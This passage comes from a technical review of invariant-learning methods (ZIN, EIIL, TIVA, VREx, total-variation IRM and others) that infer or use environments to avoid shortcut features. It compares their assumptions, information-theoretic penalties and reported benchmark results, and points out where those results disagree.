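| 99.9%, 90% | 80% | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 65.3% |

ZIN comes within one percentage point of IRM in every row, so it loses almost nothing by having to find the environments. But the simulation is favourable to ZIN because time meets both requirements exactly. In a similar simulation with two pairs of identical regions, ZIN merged the duplicates and beat IRM, which was given the true regions, by 87.2% to 82.2%.

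To predict house prices, Lin and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested on newer ones, with the year of construction as the auxiliary variable. In the worst test environment, ZIN had a mean squared error of 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.68 for IRM with each decade as an environment. EIIL's error was 1.39, or 1.42 when it was also given the year.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with annotations such as "young" or "eyeglasses". The task was to recognise smiling faces, and Lin and colleagues selected the photographs so that smiling was correlated with gender in training. They withheld the gender annotation from ZIN but gave it up to seven others.

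| Method | Average test accuracy | Worst-case test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, 1 attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, 4 attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
| ZIN, 7 attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM with environments based on gender | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using a single attribute was useless, but using seven recovered most of the benefit of knowing gender, which fits the advice to use many. However, one of the seven is "high cheekbones", and smiling lifts the cheeks. If the annotators were responding to the smile, this attribute is a child of the label and violates Lin and colleagues' rule. In that case, the good result suggests that ZIN can work despite a mild violation.

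The land-cover experiment compares two choices of auxiliary variable. The classifier uses satellite measurements to identify six types of land, and is trained on data from outside Africa and tested on data from Africa. ERM reached 58.3% accuracy in the African test. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude but only 62.5% with climate variables. Lin and colleagues explain that climate helps to predict the type of land directly, so it violates the first requirement. EIIL, which uses no auxiliary variable, reached 64.8%, so ZIN with an unsuitable auxiliary variable can do worse than a method without one.

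### Partitions from a biased model

EIIL replaces the auxiliary variable with an assumption about ordinary training. Its first stage keeps a reference model fixed, usually one trained by ERM, and assigns each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. It adjusts these probabilities to maximise IRM's gradient penalty on the reference model. The second stage trains a new model on the inferred environments.

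Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the most informative partition separates the examples where the shortcut matches the label from those where it doesn't. In the coin example, this partition needed a λ of only 0.6. For bird photographs, it puts land birds on land and water birds on water in one environment, and the mismatched birds in the other. With environments inferred this way, accuracy for the worst-off group in Waterbirds was 18% higher than with ERM.

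A partition by label violates the invariance condition just as strongly, but it would make the conditional mutual information penalty useless. Using the gradient penalty avoids this partition when the reference model uses only X₂ and gives calibrated probabilities. In the coin data, the gradients from right and wrong predictions then cancel within each label class, so the gradient penalty is zero. Corollary 1 therefore removes EIIL's guarantee, but EIIL does not necessarily choose the worst partition available.

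EIIL's main weakness is that it depends on the reference model. If that model relies on the cause, EIIL separates the examples where the cause matches the label from the others, and the second stage then removes the cause. This explains the failure on the reversed digits. The time-shift table shows the same dependence. EIIL does worst, at 16.8%, where the cause agrees with the label more often than the shortcut does on average (90% against 85%). It does best, at 59.4%, where the shortcut's agreement exceeds the cause's by the most (95% against 80%).

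Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the environments and updating the model, but this brought no benefit. *ProME* (2026) returns to the idea by taking its partitions from checkpoints of the model being trained. A partition based on a fixed reference model reflects how that model arranges the data, so it may not suit the representation that training produces later. Using checkpoints addresses this mismatch, but a checkpoint that relies on the cause could still produce a misleading partition.

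### The same limit for graphs

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a matching negative result for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. In each graph, one part determines the label and another is a shortcut. Suppose the causal part disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. In the pooled data, both disagree 20% of the time, and swapping their roles leaves the distribution unchanged, so the shortcut can't be identified without environment labels.

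Generating new environments doesn't solve the problem either. Some methods split each graph into an estimated causal part and an estimated shortcut, then recombine parts from different graphs. If a method confuses the two, the new graphs keep each shortcut with its original label but pair it with the causal part of a random graph. In one of the paper's examples, the causal part disagrees with the label 25% of the time before recombination and 50% afterwards, so it no longer carries any information about the label.

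Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two assumptions under which learning is possible. The shortcut's relation to the label must differ between at least two environments, and the same part, cause or shortcut, must be the stronger predictor in every environment. They argue that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but it can't do so alone. The shortcut is the stronger predictor in both environments of the original coin process, and the cause is the stronger predictor in both environments of its mirror image, so both processes satisfy the assumption. They still produce the same pooled data.

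In GALA, the extra information has to come from the choice of an assistant model, which should respond strongly to shortcuts. GALA separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. GALA improved accuracy by up to 30% on several graph datasets, but like EIIL, it needs a model whose mistakes come from relying on shortcuts.

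### Clusters in the data

Liu and colleagues' heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) learns the hidden environments and the invariant relationship together from the pooled data. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method to features learned by neural networks. One module divides the data into environments, and a second uses them to find an invariant direction in feature space. The first module then divides the data again, based on differences orthogonal to that direction.

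According to Lin and colleagues, HRM assumes that spurious features differ more between clusters than causal features do. This is plausible if the same animals appear against very different backgrounds. If the animals vary more than the backgrounds, the clusters may reflect the causal features instead. HRM had the second-lowest worst-case error on house prices, at 0.57, but its accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing, in every time-shift simulation.

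### Looking for the auxiliary variable in the input

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to avoid choosing an auxiliary variable by hand. Their method, TIVA, searches the input for features that are independent of the label and uses them in place of A. Independence from the label can be estimated directly from the data, unlike independence given the unknown causes.

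Their proof assumes faithfulness, which implies that a variable independent of the label can't be an effect of it. The variable is then also independent of the label given the label's parents, so it meets ZIN's first requirement. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because faithfulness excludes processes in which an influence on the label happens to cancel out.

The argument covers variables in the causal graph, but one version of TIVA builds new features from the input, and the argument can fail for these. In the coin example, one such feature is whether X₁ and X₂ agree. They agree 67.5% of the time for either label, so this feature is independent of the label. But X₁ and this feature together determine X₂. If the feature is used as the environment, the penalty is 0.208 nats for the cause X₁ and zero for the pair (X₁, X₂), so it would favour keeping the shortcut.

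The features must also contain information about the shortcuts. When Tan and colleagues replaced time in the simulation with random noise independent of everything else, TIVA did about as well as ERM. With time available, its results were mixed. In the table, TIVA-s selects existing features and TIVA-f builds new ones. Scores are for the worst case, except on land cover, where they are for the African test.

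| Task | ZIN | TIVA-s | TIVA-f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shift, easiest setting (accuracy) | 85.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Time shift, hardest setting (accuracy) | 64.7% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| CelebA (accuracy) | 67.3% | 45.7% | 60.3% |
| Land cover (accuracy) | 66.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| House prices (squared error) | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

TIVA does better than ZIN on house prices and land cover, perhaps because it can find useful variables that a researcher would overlook. It does much worse in the hardest simulation, even though the right variable, time, is among its inputs.

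### Total variation

Later work changes the penalty but keeps the auxiliary variable. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, interpret IRM's gradient penalty as a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain. Image processing uses total variation to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. If $G_e$ is the size of the loss gradient in environment e, the usual penalty is the average of $G_e^2$. Their new version squares the average instead:

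$$\Bigl(\sum_e p(e)\,G_e\Bigr)^2\;\le\;\sum_e p(e)\,G_e^2.$$

The two versions are equal when the gradient has the same size in every environment, as it does for X₂ in the coin example. Otherwise, the new version gives less weight to a single environment with a large gradient. Lai and Wang argue that this makes the loss less sensitive to changes between environments. Their method for data without environment labels, Minimax-TV, infers environments from auxiliary variables, so ZIN's requirements still matter.

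They also prove that no fixed λ can give the best worst-case performance in general, so λ should depend on the representation. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, implement this with a network that computes λ from the encoder's parameters. They train this network to increase the penalty and the encoder to reduce the total loss. Since a larger λ always increases a positive penalty, training constantly pushes λ up, and their theory prevents unlimited growth by assuming bounded parameters. In their experiments, learning λ raised ZIN's worst-case accuracy on CelebA from 60.3% to 69.0% and lowered its worst-case error on house prices from 0.45 to 0.40.

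### Repeated experiments disagree

These papers and *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (2026) also retest the earlier methods. The table compares worst-case accuracy on CelebA. The first column has the scores from Lin and colleagues and from Tan and colleagues, and the other columns have those from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers.

| Method | 2022–23 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
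|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 50.5% | 54.2% | 72.4% | 49.5% |
| TIVA | 60.3% | 61.6% | 72.8% | 59.4% |
| ZIN | 67.3% | 76.2% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Minimax-TV | – | 81.5% | 55.4% | – |

ZIN beats EIIL by 16 to 22 points in three of the comparisons and loses by 12 in the fourth. Wang, Lai and Zhong gave EIIL and TIVA the seven extra attributes too, which may explain why those methods did so well in 2025. It doesn't explain why Minimax-TV fell by 26 points between two papers that share an author. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop either, because the reported standard deviations for Minimax-TV are at most three points.

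Results on house prices disagree similarly. EIIL's worst-case error was 1.39 in the original comparison, 0.56 in 2024, 0.50 in 2025 and 0.93 in 2026, while ZIN's ranged from 0.45 to 0.62. The experimental setup can therefore matter more than the choice of method, and no ranking of the methods on these two datasets is reliable.

### Checking an inferred partition

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests constructed environments before using them. It requires one or more input features to carry at least 0.05 nats of information about the environment, on the grounds that a penalty otherwise has nothing to act on. All of its partitions pass, with values from 0.396 to 0.626 nats.

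That paper penalises the variance of the loss between environments. Such high values would be a bad sign for the conditional mutual information penalty, because they limit how large it can be. If one feature removes 0.626 of the 0.693 nats of uncertainty about two equally common environments, the penalty on any representation that keeps this feature is at most the remaining 0.067 nats.

A second check in the same paper measures how much information the label and an ERM model's prediction each carry about the environment, and subtracts the prediction's amount from the label's. The paper treats a difference near zero as a sign that the input accounts for the link between environment and label. In the coin example, the label and the predicted label each have the same distribution in both environments, so the difference is exactly zero. But knowing the environment improves the prediction from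 X₁ and X₂ by 0.0085 nats. Estimating $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ directly on held-out data would detect this dependence, but it couldn't show whether a shortcut or an unsuitable partition was responsible.

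## How does it differ from other invariance penalties?

Researchers use several penalties against shortcuts, which all compare environments but require different things to stay the same. In the table, $L_e$ is the pooled classifier's risk in environment e.

| Penalty | Quantity driven to zero | What a zero means | Name in fairness research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | $I(Z;E)$ | The features have the same distribution in every environment | Independence |
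| Class-conditional adversarial training | $I(Z;E\mid Y)$ | Within each class, the features have the same distribution in every environment | Separation |
| Conditional mutual information | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ | For given features, the label has the same distribution in every environment | Sufficiency |
| IRM, practical version | Squared gradient of $L_e$ | In no environment would slightly rescaling the log-odds lower the loss | A relaxation of sufficiency |
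| VREx | Variance of $L_e$ across environments | The classifier has the same risk in every environment | None |

The names independence, separation and sufficiency come from work on classifiers that should treat groups of people alike, where the group plays the role of E. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants. Independence, also known as statistical parity, requires the scores to have the same distribution in every group. Separation, or equalized odds, requires this within each of two sets of applicants, those who repay and those who default. Sufficiency requires applicants with the same score to have the same chance of repayment in every group.

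### Removing the environment from the features

In domain-adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the environment from $Z$, and the encoder is trained to make it fail. Unlike a penalty on $I(Y;E\mid Z)$, this can remove from $Z$ the information about the metal token that the pneumonia classifier used to identify hospitals.

Hospitals also differ in how common pneumonia is. If Z has the same distribution in two hospitals, a classifier using Z must diagnose pneumonia equally often in both. If the true rates are 10% and 50%, its error rates in the two hospitals add up to at least 40 percentage points, however clear the scans are. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies which combinations of accuracy and independence a representation can reach. It points out that when the label and the environment are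 related, a representation generally cannot keep all information about the label while removing all information about the environment.

An independence penalty also doesn't depend on the label, so it can miss a shortcut. In the coin example, the shortcut X₂ is a fair coin in both environments, so the penalty $I(X_2;E)$ is zero. X₂ predicts the label better than the cause does, so the objective would select it.

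The class-conditional version also gives the second network the label. It doesn't penalize different rates of pneumonia, because it compares sick patients only with sick patients. But it can penalize a cause whose frequency changes. In the beer example, favourable smell sentences are more common in the second environment, even among reviews with the same smell score. The smell sentence therefore has a class-conditional penalty of 0.0018 nats, while the overall verdict, which depends only on the score, has none. The conditional mutual information penalty reverses this order, with zero for the smell sentence and 0.0012 nats for the verdict.

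The earlier identity

$$I(Z;E\mid Y)+I(Y;E)=I(Y;E\mid Z)+I(Z;E)$$

also explains when the two penalties agree. If each label is equally common in every environment, $I(Y;E)$ is zero, and a zero class-conditional penalty forces both terms on the right to zero. In that case it is the stricter requirement, and it also excludes representations that reveal the environment. If label frequencies differ, either penalty can be zero while the other is positive.

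### Equal means and equal distributions

Under squared error, the optimal prediction is the label's conditional mean. For one classifier to be optimal in every environment, as IRM requires, these means must match:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z,E=e]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z]$$

for every environment in which the value z occurs. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, describe this as the minimal requirement in invariant learning, and equality of the whole conditional distribution as a stronger one.

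Equal distributions always have equal means. The converse holds for a label that is 0 or 1, because its mean is the probability of a 1, which fixes the whole distribution. It fails for a label with three numerical values. Suppose that at some value of Z, the label is always 1 in the first environment, and 0 or 2 with equal probability in the second. The mean is 1 in both, yet the label reveals the environment completely. If both environments are equally common at that value, $I(Y;E\mid Z=z)$ is 0.693 nats, the largest possible value. (If the numbers only name three classes, one encodes each class as its own yes-or-no variable. The means are then the class probabilities, and the two conditions coincide again.)

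IRM only requires the label's mean given the features to be the same in every environment, and this can be better than requiring the whole conditional distribution to match. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, describe a model in which the label is a fixed function of its causes plus zero-mean noise, whose distribution may differ between environments. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label equals its cause X₁ plus noise with a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The mean of the label given X₁ is the same in both, so X₁ satisfies IRM's condition. But the conditional mutual information penalty on X₁ is 0.0263 nats if the environments are equally common, because the spread of the label around X₁ differs. X₁ also fails the independence condition, because its own spread differs between environments.

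IRM's practical version, which tests only whether rescaling the log-odds would help, checks less than equal means. Suppose Z is 0 or 1 equally often, with these chances of a positive label:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Z = 0 | 30% | 10% | 20% |

In environment 1, the pooled classifier is underconfident when Z = 1 and overconfident when Z = 0, and the two effects on the gradient cancel. They also cancel in environment 2, so IRM's practical penalty is zero. The conditional mutual information is positive, at 0.0324 nats, because the label's probability differs by 20 percentage points between environments for both values of Z.

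### Equal risks

VREx, short for variance risk extrapolation, comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. It minimises

$$\sum_e L_e+\lambda\,\operatorname{Var}_e(L_e).$$

They prove that as λ grows, this objective goes to infinity unless the risks are equal in all training environments. The penalty needs no second classifier, and it detects the shortcut in the coin example. There, the pooled classifier on X₂ has risks of 0.509 and 0.336 nats in the two environments, while the risk on X₁ is 0.562 nats in both.

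But risks can be equal across environments even when the label's distribution differs. In the table above, the pooled classifier's risk is 0.500 nats in both environments, so VREx does not penalize the difference either.

VREx makes the opposite error when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a classifier uses only the animal's shape, which determines the label with 99% certainty in sharp photographs and 70% in blurred ones. In one environment 10% of the photographs are blurred, and in the other 50% are. The label's distribution given the shape and the sharpness is the same in both, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But the risks are 0.111 and 0.333 nats, so VREx penalises the right features. It also penalises the cause in the example with unequal noise, where the mean squared errors are 10 and 20.

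Krueger and colleagues present robustness to changes in the input distribution as an advantage of their method. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) show in *Weighted Risk Invariance* that the method can fail under such changes, even with unlimited data, if the invariant features change in frequency and the noise is uneven. In the same setting, IRM finds the invariant predictor with enough data but performs poorly with limited data.

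Their remedy weights each example by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. Sharp photographs then have a total weight of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in both environments, and blurred ones 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the weighted risks are equal. For linear regression, they prove that a model with equal weighted risks uses no spurious features, provided that there are more environments than spurious features and no degenerate coincidences. The method has to learn the invariant features and their frequencies together, because the weights depend on features that aren't known in advance.

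### A bound on the error in new environments

In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré connect the conditional mutual information to test error. They let $T$ equal 1 for training data and 0 for test data, so $I(Y;T\mid Z)$ measures how much the relation between the features $Z$ and the label $Y$ differs between training and test. It can't be computed during training because it involves the test labels.

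Suppose that whether a data point ends up in training or test depends only on its environment and independent noise. Then

$$I(Y;T\mid Z)\le I(Y;E\mid Z).$$

The proof has two steps. First, learning both T and E reduces the uncertainty about Y at least as much as learning T alone. Second, once E is known, T adds no information about Y, because T contains only E and noise.

A second inequality leads from there to the classifier q. For any value z that occurs in both training and test,

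$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_{\text{test}},q)\le\left(\sqrt{\frac{I(Y;T\mid Z=z)}{2\alpha}}+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,q)}{2}}\right)^{2},$$

where all three distributions are those of the label given z. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. If the classifier fits the training data well and the first term is small, its predictions at z are also close to the truth in the test data. The number α is the smaller of the shares of training and test data among examples with this z. Federici and colleagues use the overall shares instead, but the inequality can then fail at values of Z that are rare in the test data.

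The bound leaves out the predictive information that Z discards, which also adds to test error, so a constant Z can satisfy the bound and still be useless. Keeping everything does not work either, because the training and test errors, measured as divergences from the true probabilities, add up to at least $I(Y;T\mid X)/(1-\alpha)$, where α is now the smaller overall share. On the usual coloured digits, this minimum is 0.33 nats.

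The guarantee holds only if a representation with zero penalty exists and a penalty that is zero in the training environments stays zero when the test environments are included. The second condition is a strong assumption, because the E in the bound covers all environments. A small penalty in training therefore doesn't guarantee a small test error. On the coloured digits, colour has a penalty of only 0.0100 nats in training, but this rises to 0.289 nats when the test environment is included, just above the actual shift of 0.283.

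Separation has a bound of its own:

$$I(Y;T\mid Z)\le I(Y;T)+I(Z;E\mid Y).$$

It still holds if the label affects which data end up in training, for example because a hospital contributes more scans of sick patients. The term $I(Y;T)$ is zero if each label is as common in training as in test. If not, but the test frequencies are known, one can correct the classifier by multiplying each label's predicted probability by the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one.

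### Three versions of the coloured digits

Federici and colleagues then built three datasets from the same digits and colours. In all three, colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test. Whether the digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9) agrees with the label 75% of the time. Only the way the data arise differs:

- In the original version, the digit determines the label up to noise, and digits are equally common in every environment.
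- In the digit-shift version, the environment also changes the digits. Low digits make up 60% of the first training environment and 20% of the second.
- In the label-shift version, the environment changes the label frequencies by the same amounts, and the label determines the digit instead of the other way round.

The table gives the three penalties in training, in nats.

| Version and feature | $I(Z;E)$ | $I(Z;E\mid Y)$ | $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ |
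|---|---|---|---|
| Original, digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, colour | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Digit shift, digit | 0.0633 | 0.0481 | 0 |
| Digit shift, colour | 0.0064 | 0.0076 | 0.0164 |
| Label shift, digit | 0.0152 | 0 | 0.0481 |
| Label shift, colour | 0.0258 | 0.0068 | 0.0444 |

(For colour under digit shift, the paper prints an $I(Z;E)$ of 0.000636, but the probabilities it lists give 0.00636.)

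Sufficiency and separation both succeed on the original version, but only sufficiency succeeds under digit shift, and only separation succeeds under label shift. Independence is not the best criterion on any of these versions. Which criterion to use depends on whether the environment acts on the label's causes or on the label itself, and we can't determine that from the data alone.

Under label shift, the conditional mutual information penalty is lower for colour than for the digit. It is 0.0633 nats for a constant and 0.0371 for colour and digit together, the lowest of the four representations. The pair also predicts best, so minimising the objective selects it at every λ.

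These results concern the ideal criteria, which Federici and colleagues could compute exactly and optimise directly because an image contains no information about the label or environment beyond its digit and colour. They then trained neural networks with the usual approximations, and the results were often worse. Under digit shift, IRM ended far from the optimum although sufficiency is the right criterion there. They blame the relaxation and a gradient that quickly shrank towards zero as λ increased. Larger batches made the gradient less noisy but no larger. Under label shift, class-conditional adversarial training was unstable even with 64 updates of the second network for each update of the encoder. The experiments support the aim of the conditional mutual information penalty, but they did not test training with its two-classifier version.

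### The case for keeping environment information

All these penalties assume that differences between environments are a nuisance. Slavutsky and Blei, in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, argue against this when the environment affects the label directly. Their argument rests on the identity given earlier for the information that a representation discards. That identity follows from splitting what X and E together reveal about the label, for someone who already has Z, in two orders:

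$$I(Y;X,E\mid Z)=I(Y;E\mid Z)+I(Y;X\mid E,Z),$$

$$I(Y;X,E\mid Z)=I(Y;X\mid Z)+I(Y;E\mid X,Z).$$

Because Z is computed from X, it adds nothing once X is known, and the last term equals $I(Y;E\mid X)$. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

$$I(Y;X\mid Z)=I(Y;E\mid Z)+I(Y;X\mid E,Z)-I(Y;E\mid X).$$

The left side is the predictive information lost by using Z instead of X. The last term does not depend on the representation, so lowering the penalty $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ reduces the loss only if $I(Y;X\mid E,Z)$ rises by less than the penalty falls. $I(Y;X\mid E,Z)$ is the information about the label that the discarded part of the input would add if Z and the environment were already known.

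In the coin example, moving from the shortcut X₂ to the cause X₁ lowers the penalty by 0.0100 nats but raises the second quantity from 0.0668 to 0.2164, so the total loss grows from 0.0682 to 0.2079 nats. Slavutsky and Blei assume that new environments come from the same population as the training ones, and they minimise the average risk over that population. The penalty is meant for cases where this assumption fails, so the identity can be used to calculate how much protection increases the loss, but not whether the protection is worth that increase.

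Their alternative is a random-intercept model. For a yes-or-no label, the log-odds in environment e are

$$\beta\cdot f(x)+\gamma_e,\qquad \gamma_e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where f is a neural network shared by all environments and $\gamma_e$ shifts every prediction in environment e by the same amount. Training estimates β, f and the variance σ². For a new environment, whose shift is unknown, the model averages its predictions over all possible shifts. This makes it more cautious. With shared log-odds of 2 and σ = 2, the predicted probability falls from 88% to about 77%. The predicted class never changes, because positive and negative shifts are equally likely.

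Slavutsky and Blei compare this model with ERM, IRM and VREx in four experiments:

- **Simulated numerical labels.** When the environment simply adds a constant to the label, the model comes close to the lowest possible risk, while the others get worse as that effect grows. It also has the lowest risk when the environment changes the cause's effect, which a shared shift can't fully represent.
- **Coloured digits.** The model's lead on this benchmark holds even in test environments where colour's effect on the label is reversed. A random intercept cannot represent a reversed colour effect, so this advantage must come from the features that training produces.
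- **Molecules.** On the four molecular tasks described earlier, the model has not only the best accuracy but also the most reliable probabilities. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is between 3.5% and 12.9%. The best competitor's is between 9.4% and 24.5%.
- **Tumour images from several hospitals.** It has the highest accuracy and the lowest loss in the held-out hospitals.

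The molecule results call for caution. On two of the four tasks, the model's accuracy is 82.8% and 86.6% with a standard deviation of 0.000 across runs, as it would be if the model always predicted the more common class. Predicting the class frequencies as probabilities for every molecule would give mean squared errors of about 0.142 and 0.116, close to the reported 0.149 and 0.120. The model may therefore have done best on these tasks by avoiding overconfident mistakes, without learning much about the molecules.

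Slavutsky and Blei also acknowledge that a single shift per environment is a narrow model of how environments differ. It suits hospitals that apply stricter or looser diagnostic criteria to every patient, but not hospitals that weigh individual symptoms differently.

### Invariances that only some environments share

A more moderate proposal keeps invariance but doesn't require it everywhere. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that demanding invariance across more and more environments removes useful features along with shortcuts. Their argument concerns the class-conditional penalty $I(Z;E\mid Y)$, not $I(Y;E\mid Z)$. They consider the objective

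$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\sum_{i<j}I(Z;E\mid Y,\;E\in\{i,j\}),$$

which has one penalty for each pair of environments. Each new environment adds penalties that can't be negative, so the best achievable value can only fall or stay the same. They also prove that, if the penalties are exactly zero, the best representation's information about the label can't increase.

The proof treats $I(Z;Y)$ as fixed while environments are added, although new environments change the pooled data and so can change this term. Removing a shortcut also always reduces predictive power in training, so some loss of information is intended. The constraint for $I(Y;E\mid Z)$ tightens in the same way as environments are added, because a label distribution that is the same in all environments is also the same in any subset of them. The example by Choraria and colleagues, in which a cause reverses its effect in some environments,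 shows the corresponding problem for that penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues also state that requiring invariance only within suitable subsets can preserve all the predictive information in those subsets. They assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same throughout each subset, which is a sufficiency condition, but the constraint they impose is separation. Their assumption isn't enough to support the claim. In the digit-shift data, if the input is the digit alone, $p(y\mid x)$ is the same in both training environments, yet the digit has a class-conditional penalty of 0.0481 nats.

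Nguyen and colleagues' method, MESSI, has six small networks called experts and a router that sets how much each expert contributes to a prediction. It aligns the features of a class between two environments only to the extent that the same expert handles that class in both. They tested the argument about growing numbers of environments by comparing MESSI with CORAL, which aligns the features of all environments. The tests used rotated and coloured digits and kept the total amount of training data fixed.

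| Method | Best accuracy | Accuracy with the most environments | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weight 1 | 71.96% | 69.38% | 2.58 points |
| CORAL, weight 100 | 70.10% | 66.46% | 3.64 points |
| CORAL, weight 500 | 67.69% | 59.78% | 7.91 points |
| MESSI | 75.31% | 73.45% | 1.86 points |

The drop grows with the penalty weight, as expected if global alignment removes useful features. But CORAL aligns features without regard to class, so this is evidence about a related penalty rather than the independence penalty itself. With total data fixed, adding environments also leaves fewer examples in each, which may contribute to the drop.

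An ablation on the PACS image dataset shows how the parts of the method affect accuracy. The experts reached 89.1% without any alignment and 87.1% when all environments were aligned. Selective alignment alone reached 89.0%, so it avoided the harm of global alignment but did not improve on using no alignment. Accuracy reached 90.9% only with additional terms that make the router decisive and spread the work among the experts.
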